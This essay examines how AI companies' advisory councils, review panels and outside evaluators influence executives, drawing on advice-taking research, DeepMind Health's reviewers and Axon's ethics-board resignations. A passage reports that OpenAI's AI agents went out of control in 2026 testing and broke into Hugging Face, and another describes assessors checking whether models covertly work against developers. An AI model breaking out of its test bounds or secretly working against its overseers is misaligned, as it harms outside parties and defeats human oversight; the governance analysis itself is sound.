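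*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 independent datasets from 53 articles, with 17,296 participants. On average, participants moved 39 per cent of the way from their own initial estimate towards the advice, a weight of 0.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). Earlier researchers had usually put the weight at around 0.3. Two equally good, independent estimates deserve equal weight, so participants would generally have been more accurate had they moved about halfway.

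The adviser's apparent quality made the clearest difference. Participants moved 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37 per cent when the description was neutral and 48 per cent when the adviser sounded expert. The actual accuracy of the advice did not independently predict how far they moved. Distinguished members may therefore win a council more attention, whether or not their judgement on the question is good. Age, sex and national culture made no detectable difference, although the data included few children or older people.

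Participants also gave advice more weight when the question was subjective or uncertain. When they knew nothing special about the adviser, they moved 35 per cent of the way towards the advice on questions with one correct answer and 55 per cent on subjective or uncertain ones, such as sales forecasts. The chance that a new chatbot will harm somebody is also uncertain, which is encouraging for councils.

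The true weights may be lower than these averages. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the published literature. Researchers also usually give a score of 0 to participants who move away from the advice, when a negative number would be more accurate, and this raises the average.

### Advice to powerful people

Few participants in these experiments held leadership positions. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (Kelly See, Elizabeth Morrison and colleagues, 2011) compared people with more and less power in four studies. In one, professionals rated their own power, and their co-workers rated how readily those professionals took advice. In another, participants reported their own power and then did an estimation task. In the last two, the researchers gave some participants more power than others. In all four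 studies, the more powerful people took less advice, apparently because they were more confident. In the fourth, their final answers were also less accurate.

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, found that participants who had been made to feel powerful discounted advice from experts and novices about equally, while other participants gave experts more weight. This was partly because the participants who felt powerful also felt competitive towards the adviser. When the researchers encouraged them to feel cooperative instead, they again listened more to the experts. If this carries over to companies, a council's expertise will have less influence on a chief executive than on someone with less power.

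The feeling of power an experimenter can produce in a few minutes is a weak substitute for years of running a company. The survey of professionals is closer to real working life, but it can't rule out that confident people both rise higher and listen less. The two papers give reason to expect a chief executive to give advice less weight than the average participant does, but they don't show how much less.

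Chief executives also choose whom to ask for advice. In *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends*, McDonald and Westphal (2003) combined a survey of chief executives with records of their companies' performance and strategy. When performance was poor, chief executives sought more advice from friends and from executives with similar backgrounds, and less from acquaintances and executives with different backgrounds. Their companies were then less likely to change strategy. The advice was about business strategy, not safety, and came from executives at other firms. Still, the finding suggests that a chief executive under commercial pressure may turn away from her council when it disagrees with her most. Scheduled meetings at least let a standing council speak to her when she might not have asked for its advice.

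### From 2 per cent to 7.4 per cent

Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a new feature will cause serious harm, and her council puts the chance at 20 per cent. If she gives the council's advice a weight of 0.3, her estimate rises by 30 per cent of the 18-point gap, to 7.4 per cent. The council has more than tripled her estimate, but she still launches the feature because the company's rule is to stop a launch at 10 per cent. To reach that threshold, she would have to give the advice a weight of about 0.44 (8 of the 18 points).

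The weights that Bailey and colleagues found fall on both sides of that figure.

| Source of the weight | Weight | New estimate | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical figure in earlier research | 0.30 | 7.4% | Yes |
| Adviser described as poor | 0.32 | 7.8% | Yes |
| Adviser described neutrally | 0.37 | 8.7% | Yes |
| Average of all the studies | 0.39 | 9.0% | Yes |
| Adviser described as good, adjusted for missing studies | 0.41 | 9.4% | Yes |
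| Adviser described as good, unadjusted | 0.48 | 10.6% | No |
| Neutral adviser, uncertain question | 0.55 | 11.9% | No |

The council could try to reach the threshold by exaggerating. If it knew that she always moved 30 per cent of the way, it could say 29 per cent instead of 20 and bring her just past 10. But if she suspected this, she would trust its figures less, and the council would face the cheap-talk problem again. Exaggeration can also fail even if she suspects nothing, because people tend to give less weight to advice that is further from their own view. For the same reason, she might give even the honest 20 per cent less than the usual weight.

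How she measures the distance between the two estimates also matters when probabilities are small. The council's figure is ten times hers. If she thinks in ratios and moves 30 per cent of the way towards it on that scale, she only doubles her estimate, to about 4 per cent. She would then have to give the council's figure a weight of about 0.7 to reach the threshold. We can't tell from experiments on city distances and coffee sales which method an executive would use for a rare disaster.

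An average weight can also mislead, because participants often keep their own figure or adopt the adviser's outright. If 30 per cent of chief executives adopted the council's figure of 20 per cent and the rest stayed at 2 per cent, the average weight would still be 0.3, but three launches in ten would stop, whereas none would if every chief executive gave the advice a weight of 0.3.

A launch decision differs from these tasks in ways that could help or hurt the council. Participants dealt with strangers through a computer in 111 of the 129 samples in the meta-analysis, and they met their advisers face to face in only two. Unlike the participants, a chief executive has a product team waiting, investors and a public promise she would have to withdraw. These give her reasons to prefer the lower estimate. But she may have known the council members for years, and she may be legally or personally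 exposed if they turn out to be right. Bailey and colleagues also did not examine choices between different kinds of action, such as launching a feature and redesigning it.

The largest difference between these experiments and a council is that the advisers in the experiments usually gave only a number, while a council can explain its reasoning. The experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to how far an unexplained opinion moves people, but a poor guide to what a good argument can do.

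### Arguments with the best chance

New facts are most useful when the chief executive can check them. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the listener can verify at once, from soft information, which she can treat only as a suggestion. With hard information, the adviser's bias matters little. If a council gives her the steps a 14-year-old can use to get past the age check in two minutes, she can have an engineer try them that afternoon. She should still ask what the council left out, since a cautious adviser can select true facts that all support the same conclusion.

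OpenAI's council argued that minors would get around the age checks and that erotic chats would foster emotional dependence. The company could test the first claim but had no quick way to check the second. The council could have strengthened the second argument by proposing a specific study and agreeing with the company in advance on what result would justify cancelling the feature.

Shared goals reduce the bias that makes advice hard to believe. A council that cares about lawsuits and lost users as well as harm to teenagers is closer to the chief executive's own position, so she has less reason to discount its advice. Blume and Deimen (2024) find a similar pattern in a model of employment contracts, where the best contract lets talk influence decisions if there is little conflict and rules this out if the conflict is extreme. But a council can't create shared goals just by changing how it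 talks. If she thinks the members mention lawsuits only because they want the feature cancelled, she will consider them as biased as before.

Having to persuade someone can improve what advisers choose to study. Deimen and Szalay (2017) compare an expert who can only advise with one who makes the decision himself and learns only what serves his own aims. In some situations, an expert who has to persuade gathers information that is equally useful to him and the decision-maker, who then does better by taking his advice than by letting him decide. For the same reason, a council with no vote might investigate how a feature would affect the company's customers and legal risks, as well as the harms its members know best.

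A council that can't persuade the chief executive to cancel a feature can still persuade her to adopt a cheaper safeguard. Suppose the serious harm would cost the company $500 million and cancelling the feature would cost $50 million, which gives the 10 per cent stopping rule. At 7.4 per cent, the expected harm is $37 million, so she won't cancel. The council then proposes stricter age checks that cost $20 million and remove three-quarters of the risk. They would prevent $27.75 million of expected harm, so she adopts them. At her original estimate of 2 per cent, they would have prevented only $7.5 million and she would have refused, so the council has changed her decision with a weight of only 0.3.

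This approach leaves a quarter of the risk in place. The feature launches with a 1.85 per cent chance of serious harm by the chief executive's estimate, and 5 per cent by the council's. Members who think 5 per cent is too high have improved the product without getting what they wanted, and the chief executive can truthfully say that she took their advice.

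## Access to information, staff and the chief executive

The council in the last example could propose stricter age checks only because it knew how badly the existing ones worked. The company has that kind of information and can choose not to share it. A council's access has four parts, and a company can grant any one of them without the others.

| Part of access | Wide | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The council hears of a plan before the leadership has committed itself | The council hears after the announcement |
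| Evidence | Internal documents, full test results and the model itself | A presentation by the product team |
| People | Any employee, without the company's permission | Employees the company has picked |
| Channel | The chief executive or the board | The product team |

A council has more influence before the company commits to a decision, because a commitment makes the decision more expensive to reverse. In the last example, serious harm would cost the company $500 million and cancelling the feature would cost $50 million, so the chief executive would cancel it once the risk reached 10 per cent. If she had already promised the feature in public, and breaking the promise would cost another $25 million, she would cancel only at 15 per cent. A council that raised her estimate of the risk to 12 per cent would therefore change her decision only if it reached her before the promise. OpenAI briefed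 its well-being council on adult mode three months after Sam Altman had promised it on X. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced a plan for Taser-armed drones in schools before its ethics board had reviewed it.

Early access can also leave a council with little to evaluate, because nobody has tested a feature when a team first proposes it. By the time test results exist, the company may have set a launch date. A single consultation will therefore usually come too early for the council to have evidence or too late for it to easily influence the launch.

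The right to question staff lets a council learn things that no document records. The council can request a test report only if it knows the report exists. If the team skipped the test, there is no report, but an engineer could mention the omission in conversation. She is less likely to do so if her manager arranged the meeting and attends it.

### A personal line to the chief executive

An adviser who can telephone the chief executive may still have nothing useful to tell her. Suppose the product team tells her that a feature's age checks work, and she tells the adviser. If he has no other source, he can only reason from what she told him. When he then agrees that the feature sounds safe, she may think she has a second opinion, although both opinions rest on the product team's claim. He would help her more if he had seen the test results and she had not.

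Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI when it launched in 2023. He took a salary of one dollar and no shares, which removed an obvious financial reason to avoid criticising the company. In July 2025, researchers at other companies criticised xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Hendrycks wrote on X that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not yet published the results. His statement shows that he knew of the tests, but not whether he saw the results in time to object or whether an objection would have changed Musk's plans.

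Microsoft's Aether committee, which advises the company's leadership, is made up of senior staff, who should find it easier than outsiders to learn what their colleagues are building. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who helped set it up, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales because of the committee's work, and had written limits on use into other contracts. If that is right, Aether had more influence than most advisory bodies can claim. But this is Microsoft's own account, and Horvitz didn't name the customers, so outsiders can't check whether Microsoft would have turned some of them away anyway.

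### DeepMind Health's reviewers

The best-documented case of wide access comes from DeepMind Health, a unit of Google's AI company DeepMind that worked with British hospitals. Its main product was Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses when a patient's blood test suggests acute kidney injury. When the unit launched in February 2016, it announced a panel of nine Independent Reviewers, chaired by the former MP Julian Huppert.

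DeepMind gave its Health Independent Review Panel £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom the panel could hire without approval. The reviewers were unpaid. The panel spent £59,315 in its first year, and the company agreed to raise the budget (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). The reviewers signed no non-disclosure agreement and could speak freely to the press. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had personally chosen them, admitted that the company's lawyers had needed some persuading.

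The panel used this freedom to buy expertise its members lacked. It hired a security firm, First Base Technologies, which spent two weeks examining the app, the servers and the data centre. The firm found 11 vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the panel published its reports. Huppert recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies* that when he asked Microsoft's health business whether it would consider a similar audit, it told him it didn't need one because it knew its software was secure.

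The panel also commissioned a legal opinion on the most serious accusation against the company. In October and November 2015, the Royal Free hospital trust in London had sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients for testing Streams. The panel's lawyer read the unredacted contracts and concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf, which left the legal responsibility with the hospital. In the week the panel's report came out, Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law, and it took the same view of DeepMind's role as the lawyer had.

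The hospital had sent the records before the panel existed, so the reviewers were too late to influence the transfer. They could criticise the agreement behind it, but the company had already replaced that agreement by the time they reported. They also had no remit to examine the hospital and didn't discuss the transfer with it, so they investigated only the company's side of the deal. medConfidential, a group that campaigns for medical privacy, complained that their report answered "none of the obvious questions" about the unlawful copying.

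DeepMind Health's independent reviewers were allowed to see everything, but this did not ensure that they understood it all. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, wrote that the panel had received "full access". After a press briefing the same week, Quartz reported that the reviewers didn't seem entirely sure how the company used AI on health data. The nine reviewers had other jobs and were trying to follow a new technology in three projects. The panel said that it could not scrutinise everything and that one-year terms were too short to master the subject.

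### What the company changed

DeepMind Health replied in writing to each group of recommendations. In *Independent Reviewers* (2017), it promised to publish all its future contracts with the National Health Service and to address every security weakness. It also agreed to pay the reviewers £6,157 a year each, the standard rate for a part-time director of an NHS trust. It conceded less on whether hospitals might use records from its app, Streams, to monitor staff or defend lawsuits. It replied that Streams was no different from other hospital software that records when people do things.

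A year later, the panel could check these promises, and it found several changes to Streams (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018). An ergonomics firm the panel hired had asked for a warning when a phone loses its signal, and the company developed one. The firm had criticised a button labelled "Will you see this person", which let clinicians answer only yes or no. The company replaced it with three options, one of which keeps the alert in the inbox until somebody has dealt with it. Some security fixes were still only planned, but the panel was satisfied enough not to repeat the audit.

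These changes are better evidence of influence than most companies provide, because the requests were detailed, dated and public before the company acted. A team might have added a lost-signal warning anyway, but it is less likely to have come up with the same list of changes as the consultants. The panel saw the most progress in the company's work with patients and the public, but it is harder to tell how much of this the panel caused, because the regulator's investigation and hostile press coverage were pushing the company in the same direction. Huppert says the panel "definitely caused a number of improvements", though he is assessing his own work.

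All of these improvements were compatible with what the company wanted to do. In its second report, the panel raised the less comfortable question of whether Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, could order DeepMind Health to break its promises. The reviewers asked the unit to explain its business model, specify what data could ever pass to the rest of Alphabet, and find ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

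The company avoided the last point in its answer. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, wrote that the company was still developing its business model and would share its ideas later. He pointed out that existing contracts with hospitals legally restricted what it could do with patients' data. Those restrictions were a real safeguard, but the panel had asked about promises that went beyond the law, and he didn't say how those would survive.

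Five months later, on 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that it was transferring the unit to Google. Research Professional News reported that the move would also end the panel. The company said the panel focused on Britain and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. The company could have added foreign members or set up a successor. According to Huppert, neither group that took over the work has used an equivalent arrangement.

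The panel's freedom to publish had limited its access to information. Huppert says that the reviewers were entitled to hear what was happening inside DeepMind Health, but nobody could tell them about plans at Alphabet because they had signed no confidentiality agreement. He doesn't say whether they knew in advance about the transfer to Google, but it was the kind of decision they couldn't be told about. He writes that the panel could get any information it wanted apart from patient records, while Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that some members had questioned their access to information. Both accounts could be true if the missing information was at Google.

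### A board that Microsoft reportedly bypassed

DeepMind Health's reviewers at least knew which projects to examine, but a review body that relies on the company to submit its products can miss one entirely. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main commercial partner, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and defined capability levels that would trigger a review. It said several models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process.

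In late 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without telling them or getting the board's clearance, and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* takes this account from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. The account doesn't necessarily contradict Microsoft's statement, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 before its general release and still have missed the earlier test.

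The board had more formal power than an advisory council, since Microsoft was apparently supposed to get its clearance, but that made no difference when Microsoft didn't submit a test. Outsiders could have found traces of that test. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported in February 2023 that Microsoft had been testing its chatbot in public since November, and that the chatbot had already shown the erratic behaviour that later made headlines. A council can guard against such omissions by asking for a complete list of tests involving the public, including those the company thinks too small to discuss. It would still depend on the company for an honest list, unless it could also question the engineers.

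### Warnings from inside OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents went out of control during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives ignored them, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a New York Times investigation by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, who saw the messages.

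Few outside advisers will have better access than these two employees did. They worked at the company and e-mailed their warning directly to its executives before the incident, but the executives could still disregard it without immediate consequences for themselves. Acting on the e-mails might have prevented the break-in, though better monitoring could still have missed the agents. Even so, the warning was about the right subject and came early enough to be useful.

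These employees could also have taken their concern to an advisory council, if one had existed for that purpose and they had been free to contact it. The council would then have known something that a polished presentation might have left out. It could have put the matter on the agenda of its next meeting with the chief executive, which would not have forced her to act, but she would have found a question asked in person harder to overlook than an e-mail.

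### OpenAI's embedded assessors

After the Hugging Face attack, the largest AI companies promised outsiders much more access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". Altman replied the same day that "employee-like access" was a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). These evaluators, known as embedded assessors, test a company's models and safeguards from within. Although they are not advisory councils, their terms are a good guide to how much access a leading AI company will now give outsiders.

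OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
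- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs in the later stages of training.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo has published the most about its terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They can study models during and after training, and OpenAI will give them relevant code, data and monitoring records. But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI can withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

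The restrictions on talking to staff differ most from the access an employee would have. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

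An approved interview list can hide a serious fault from assessors. Suppose 200 people work on a model, five of them know about such a fault, and the company approves ten for interview. If it picked the ten at random, the chance of including at least one of the five would be only 23 per cent. The chance would be higher if the company chose the people closest to the problem, and lower if it left out known critics. If all 200 were free to contact the assessors in confidence, one worried engineer would be enough to alert them. Such a rule would help people like the two employees who e-mailed OpenAI's executives.

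What employees tell outside assessors is hard to make public. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which bar assessors from publishing what they learn from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, but OpenAI won't confirm it and Apollo can't find it in the records, Apollo can't report it. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also redact confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its findings.

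OpenAI defends the programme as a start. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. These are fair points about a first attempt, since a company has secrets to protect and much in private messages has nothing to do with safety. But they don't explain why Altman promised something much broader in September. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed along with two other safety employees, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He has reason to resent the company, but he knows the subject well because he was its technical contact for two of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

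The November terms are a clear improvement on earlier practice. In June 2026, OpenAI let METR (2026) evaluate its model GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. METR could query the finished model and a version without safeguards, read the model's raw reasoning, and study OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Apollo's pilot covers earlier stages of development and limits the reasons for which OpenAI can cut a report.

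Earlier access could matter a great deal. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded assessor, but the argument is still sound. Companies use models internally before release, so a check just before release can't prevent harm that internal use has already caused.

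Anthropic's promise was stronger, because "permanent" access would let evaluators return after an unfavourable report, whereas Apollo's pilot ends after four months. But this compares Anthropic's pledge with OpenAI's contract, and OpenAI's pledge also sounded generous before the details came out. The same questions apply to Anthropic's programme: can evaluators speak to any employee in confidence, can they read internal messages, and who decides what they publish?

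DeepMind Health's reviewers could publish whatever they learned, but nobody could tell them Alphabet's secrets. Apollo, which assesses OpenAI's models, can study them before release, but OpenAI controls part of what it may reveal. An advisory council faces the same choice between access and freedom to publish. If it mainly wants to advise the chief executive, it may be reasonable to accept confidentiality in exchange for seeing the full test results. If it expects to rely on public pressure, it needs to keep the right to describe what it saw, or at least what the company refused to show it.

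Apollo plans two public reports, each listing the questions it couldn't assess. Researchers at Nightingale have warned that OpenAI's limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If so, these lists may be the most informative part of the reports.

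## Going public and resigning

When a chief executive rejects her council's advice, the members can keep arguing, tell outsiders or leave. The usual names for these responses come from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman's study of what people do when an organisation they depend on gets worse. Voice is any attempt to change what the organisation does, whether by private complaint or public protest, and exit is leaving it. A member who writes to the chief executive or talks to a newspaper is using voice, and one who resigns and publishes her reasons is using both.

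Hirschman argued that complaints are more effective when the people making them could leave. Threatening to resign can influence a chief executive more than resigning does, because she can still avoid the damage by changing her plan. After the members have left and newspapers have reported why, dropping the plan repairs only part of the damage. If the threat works, the members also stay on the council and can use it again.

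### When a threat to resign works

Suppose a plan is worth B to the company, and a damaging public break with the council would cost it C. The chief executive thinks going ahead creates a chance p of such a break. She drops the plan if p × C is greater than B. If B is $10 million and C is $40 million, she drops it when p is above 0.25. For example, she goes ahead if p is 0.2, because the expected cost is $8 million, but drops the plan if p is 0.3, because the expected cost rises to $12 million.

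The threat of denouncing the company gives advisers leverage only to the extent that a launch makes them more likely to do it, so advisers who seem likely to leave anyway have little to bargain with. If the members have a 30 per cent chance of denouncing the company after a launch and a 10 per cent chance without one, the company's leader removes only 20 points of risk by giving way. That reduction is worth $8 million to her, which is less than the launch is worth, so she launches.

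In the table, p is the chance that the members resign multiplied by the chance that their resignation would damage the company. Secrecy pushes p towards zero, because a resignation hurts the company only if outsiders learn the reason for it.

| Situation | Chance they resign | Chance it does damage | p | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to explain why | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | $12 million |
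| Bound to secrecy | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | $2.4 million |
| Free to explain, but reluctant to leave | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | $4 million |

Only the first council stops the plan. For the second to succeed, a public break would have to cost more than $167 million.

Members are often reasonable to be reluctant to leave, since each can resign only once. A member who expects a worse plan next year may prefer to tolerate the current one and keep her seat. A chief executive who understands this can divide an objectionable plan into steps, none of which seems bad enough to resign over. Members could also leave one at a time, but each departure makes the remaining council smaller and probably less critical.

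Hirschman saw a related problem among American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections were expected and therefore easy to discount. Dissenting could satisfy the officials' sense of duty and let the government feel that it had heard the other side. A council whose members always object and never resign could end up in the same position.

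### How Axon's ethics board worked

Axon, which sells police forces Tasers, body cameras and the software that stores the cameras' footage, set up its AI ethics board in 2018. According to IAPP's *Advocates urge Axon to abandon facial recognition consideration*, its chief executive, Rick Smith, said at the time that the company was not developing face recognition but had it "under active consideration". Forty-two civil rights, technology and privacy organisations wrote to the new board that real-time face recognition on body cameras was unethical in all circumstances. Some activists Axon invited to join the board declined, partly because they would have had to sign confidentiality agreements.

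The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes the board's working rules. The board's job was to advise Axon, not to approve products. Axon promised to let the board discuss any new AI product that raised serious ethical risks before launch, and to explain how the company had built its algorithms, what data it had trained them on and how they might be misused. Members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided the board's staff and received $20,000 from Axon towards the expense. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board.

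Members had good access to Axon by the standards of such bodies. Smith regularly attended the two-day meetings. Members sent written questions to engineers and got detailed replies, and they reported that Axon had never refused them information. Employees could take ethical concerns to a board member who acted as ombudsperson. Members complained that presentations were using up their meetings and that they had learned of one product very shortly before they were due to discuss it. Axon then began sending briefings in advance and scheduling meetings to fit its development timetable.

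The confidentiality agreements let members discuss a technology once Axon had made it public. If Axon never brought it to market, they had to keep what they knew to themselves unless the company agreed otherwise. The members thought this was a fair exchange for candid conversation, but it meant they could not warn the public about a harmful product while the company was still deciding whether to build it.

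### The face-recognition advice

The board's first report, in June 2019, concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The technology performed worse on women, young people and people of colour. The board asked Axon not to develop face matching, which compares a face with those in a database, and to respond publicly. The board promised to reconsider if the technology became far more accurate and worked equally well for all groups.

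Smith accepted the advice the same day. He said in a statement, quoted in Complex's *Taser company Axon isn't down with cops using facial recognition tech*, that Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time". Because the board had published its reasons and the company had responded to them, any later change in policy would be visible.

However, Axon probably gave up little at first by making the promise. It had told the board that none of its staff were then working on adding face matching to a product. Body camera batteries could not support continuous scanning for a whole shift, and the technology performed poorly in real conditions. Axon might well have waited without any advice. The best evidence that the board influenced Axon is that Smith had been openly considering the technology the year before, then publicly ruled it out for the time being for the board's reasons.

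The members later claimed other successes in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They wrote that Axon had withdrawn a tool for collecting social media data, promoted laws to control the use of licence-plate readers and, on their advice, set up a separate coalition of community leaders. These are the members' own judgements about their influence, but they had little reason to flatter Axon in a statement denouncing it.

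### A year's work on armed drones

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop a Taser that could be attached to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the review that followed. The board considered only the use it found most persuasive. Existing Tasers have a maximum range of 25 feet, so police facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A Taser on a drone might let them subdue that person from a distance instead of killing them.

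Over about a year, the board designed a pilot programme with strict safeguards. A human would always control the weapon, and it would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it was lawful. The public would see video of each incident. Police forces would need permission from legislators, and Axon would be able to disable the weapons of any force that misused them.

Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce violence. The evidence was mixed. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10 per cent after officers received Tasers, and firearm use didn't fall. A British study found that officers used force 23 per cent more often on shifts with Tasers, but the researchers hadn't assigned the weapons at random, so more aggressive officers may have got them first.

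In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot, even assuming that Axon would adopt every safeguard. Members feared that police would misuse the drones, and that officers operating a weapon through a screen would use force more readily. They all agreed that the decision was difficult. They had written the safeguards in such detail partly because they knew Axon might go ahead anyway.

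### Five days in June

On 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A week later, an Axon employee told Friedman by e-mail that the company planned to develop Taser drones and present them as an answer to school shootings. The board had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Friedman called an emergency meeting and repeatedly urged the company to hold back.

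Smith announced the plan on 2 June. The drones would be stationed in schools and other public places, and a human operator would use one to incapacitate a gunman within 60 seconds. Near the end of its press release, Axon (2022) disclosed that most of the board had advised against police use of such drones. Axon also said it had asked the board to "re-engage" after the shootings. The board had never examined the use of these drones in schools, and it had warned for years against the kind of constant surveillance the plan would require.

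The order of the next events determines what the resignations could have caused.

| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 2 June | Axon announces the drones and later posts the board's condemnation |
| Friday 3 June | Smith defends the idea on Reddit and says the board will have a say |
| Saturday 4 June | A repost of Protocol's article carries this date; in it, members discuss whether to stay |
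| Sunday 5 June | A member tells Reuters that nine are resigning; Smith then announces a pause |
| Monday 6 June | The nine publish their joint resignation |

*Axon halts Taser drone work*, a Reuters report by Dastin and Dave (2022), gives the Sunday sequence. The engineer Wael Abd-Almageed told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were leaving, and Smith's statement came afterwards. *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, an Associated Press report by Balsamo (2022), places the halt on Monday, after the resignations. The Reuters timing is more convincing because its reporters had spoken to a departing member before the pause and recorded that Smith's statement came on Sunday.

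The published resignation letter therefore can't have caused the pause, but the decision to resign could have, because Smith evidently knew about it. Dastin and Dave quote him regretting that some members had chosen to withdraw before Axon could address their questions. He may have hoped that a pause would soften Monday's headlines or persuade someone to stay.

Public hostility is the main alternative explanation for the pause. Axon had been receiving a wave of criticism since Thursday, and Smith said he was pausing the project "in light of feedback", which could refer to the public, the board or both. The digital rights group EFF (2022) thanked both the people who had protested on social media and the board members who had resigned, but it wasn't a neutral judge because one of its lawyers was among those members. The protests and resignations also reinforced each other, because the board's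 objections gave critics an authoritative source to cite.

The resignations probably helped bring about the pause, but the private pleas before the announcement had failed. No published account shows that members told Smith before 2 June that they would leave. If they didn't warn him, he may have underestimated p. He may also have thought B was high, since he had promoted the idea in a 2019 book and plainly believed it would save children. Axon's shares rose nearly 6 per cent on the announcement, so at least some investors seem to have liked the plan.

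Accounts of the board's size differ. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), reports that nine of eleven members resigned, while Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) puts the total at 13. The correct number is almost certainly twelve, which Friedman and colleagues give and which matches the eight-to-four vote; the board had eleven members in 2019.

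Eight of the twelve members voted against the pilot and nine resigned, so at least one of those who resigned must have voted for it. Opposition to armed police drones can't fully explain the resignations. The resigning members objected that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them and had chosen a much more sweeping use than the one they had studied. They wrote that they had joined knowing they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but they would not accept the company bypassing them.

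### What happened to the drones

Axon had only paused the project. In April 2023 the company wrote that it still saw long-term opportunities for robots carrying "less-lethal" weapons. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which could already produce a bang loud enough to disorient people. By September it had no Taser drone for sale and described the idea as at an early stage, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

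The resignations delayed the plan and perhaps changed it. Axon had promised a working demonstration in 2023 and a complete system in 2024. A year after the walkout, its spokesperson was emphasising drones' potential to save the lives of officers and the public, and he didn't answer a question about demand from schools. The delay may also be partly because it is hard to build a drone that can enter a classroom and reliably hit a gunman.

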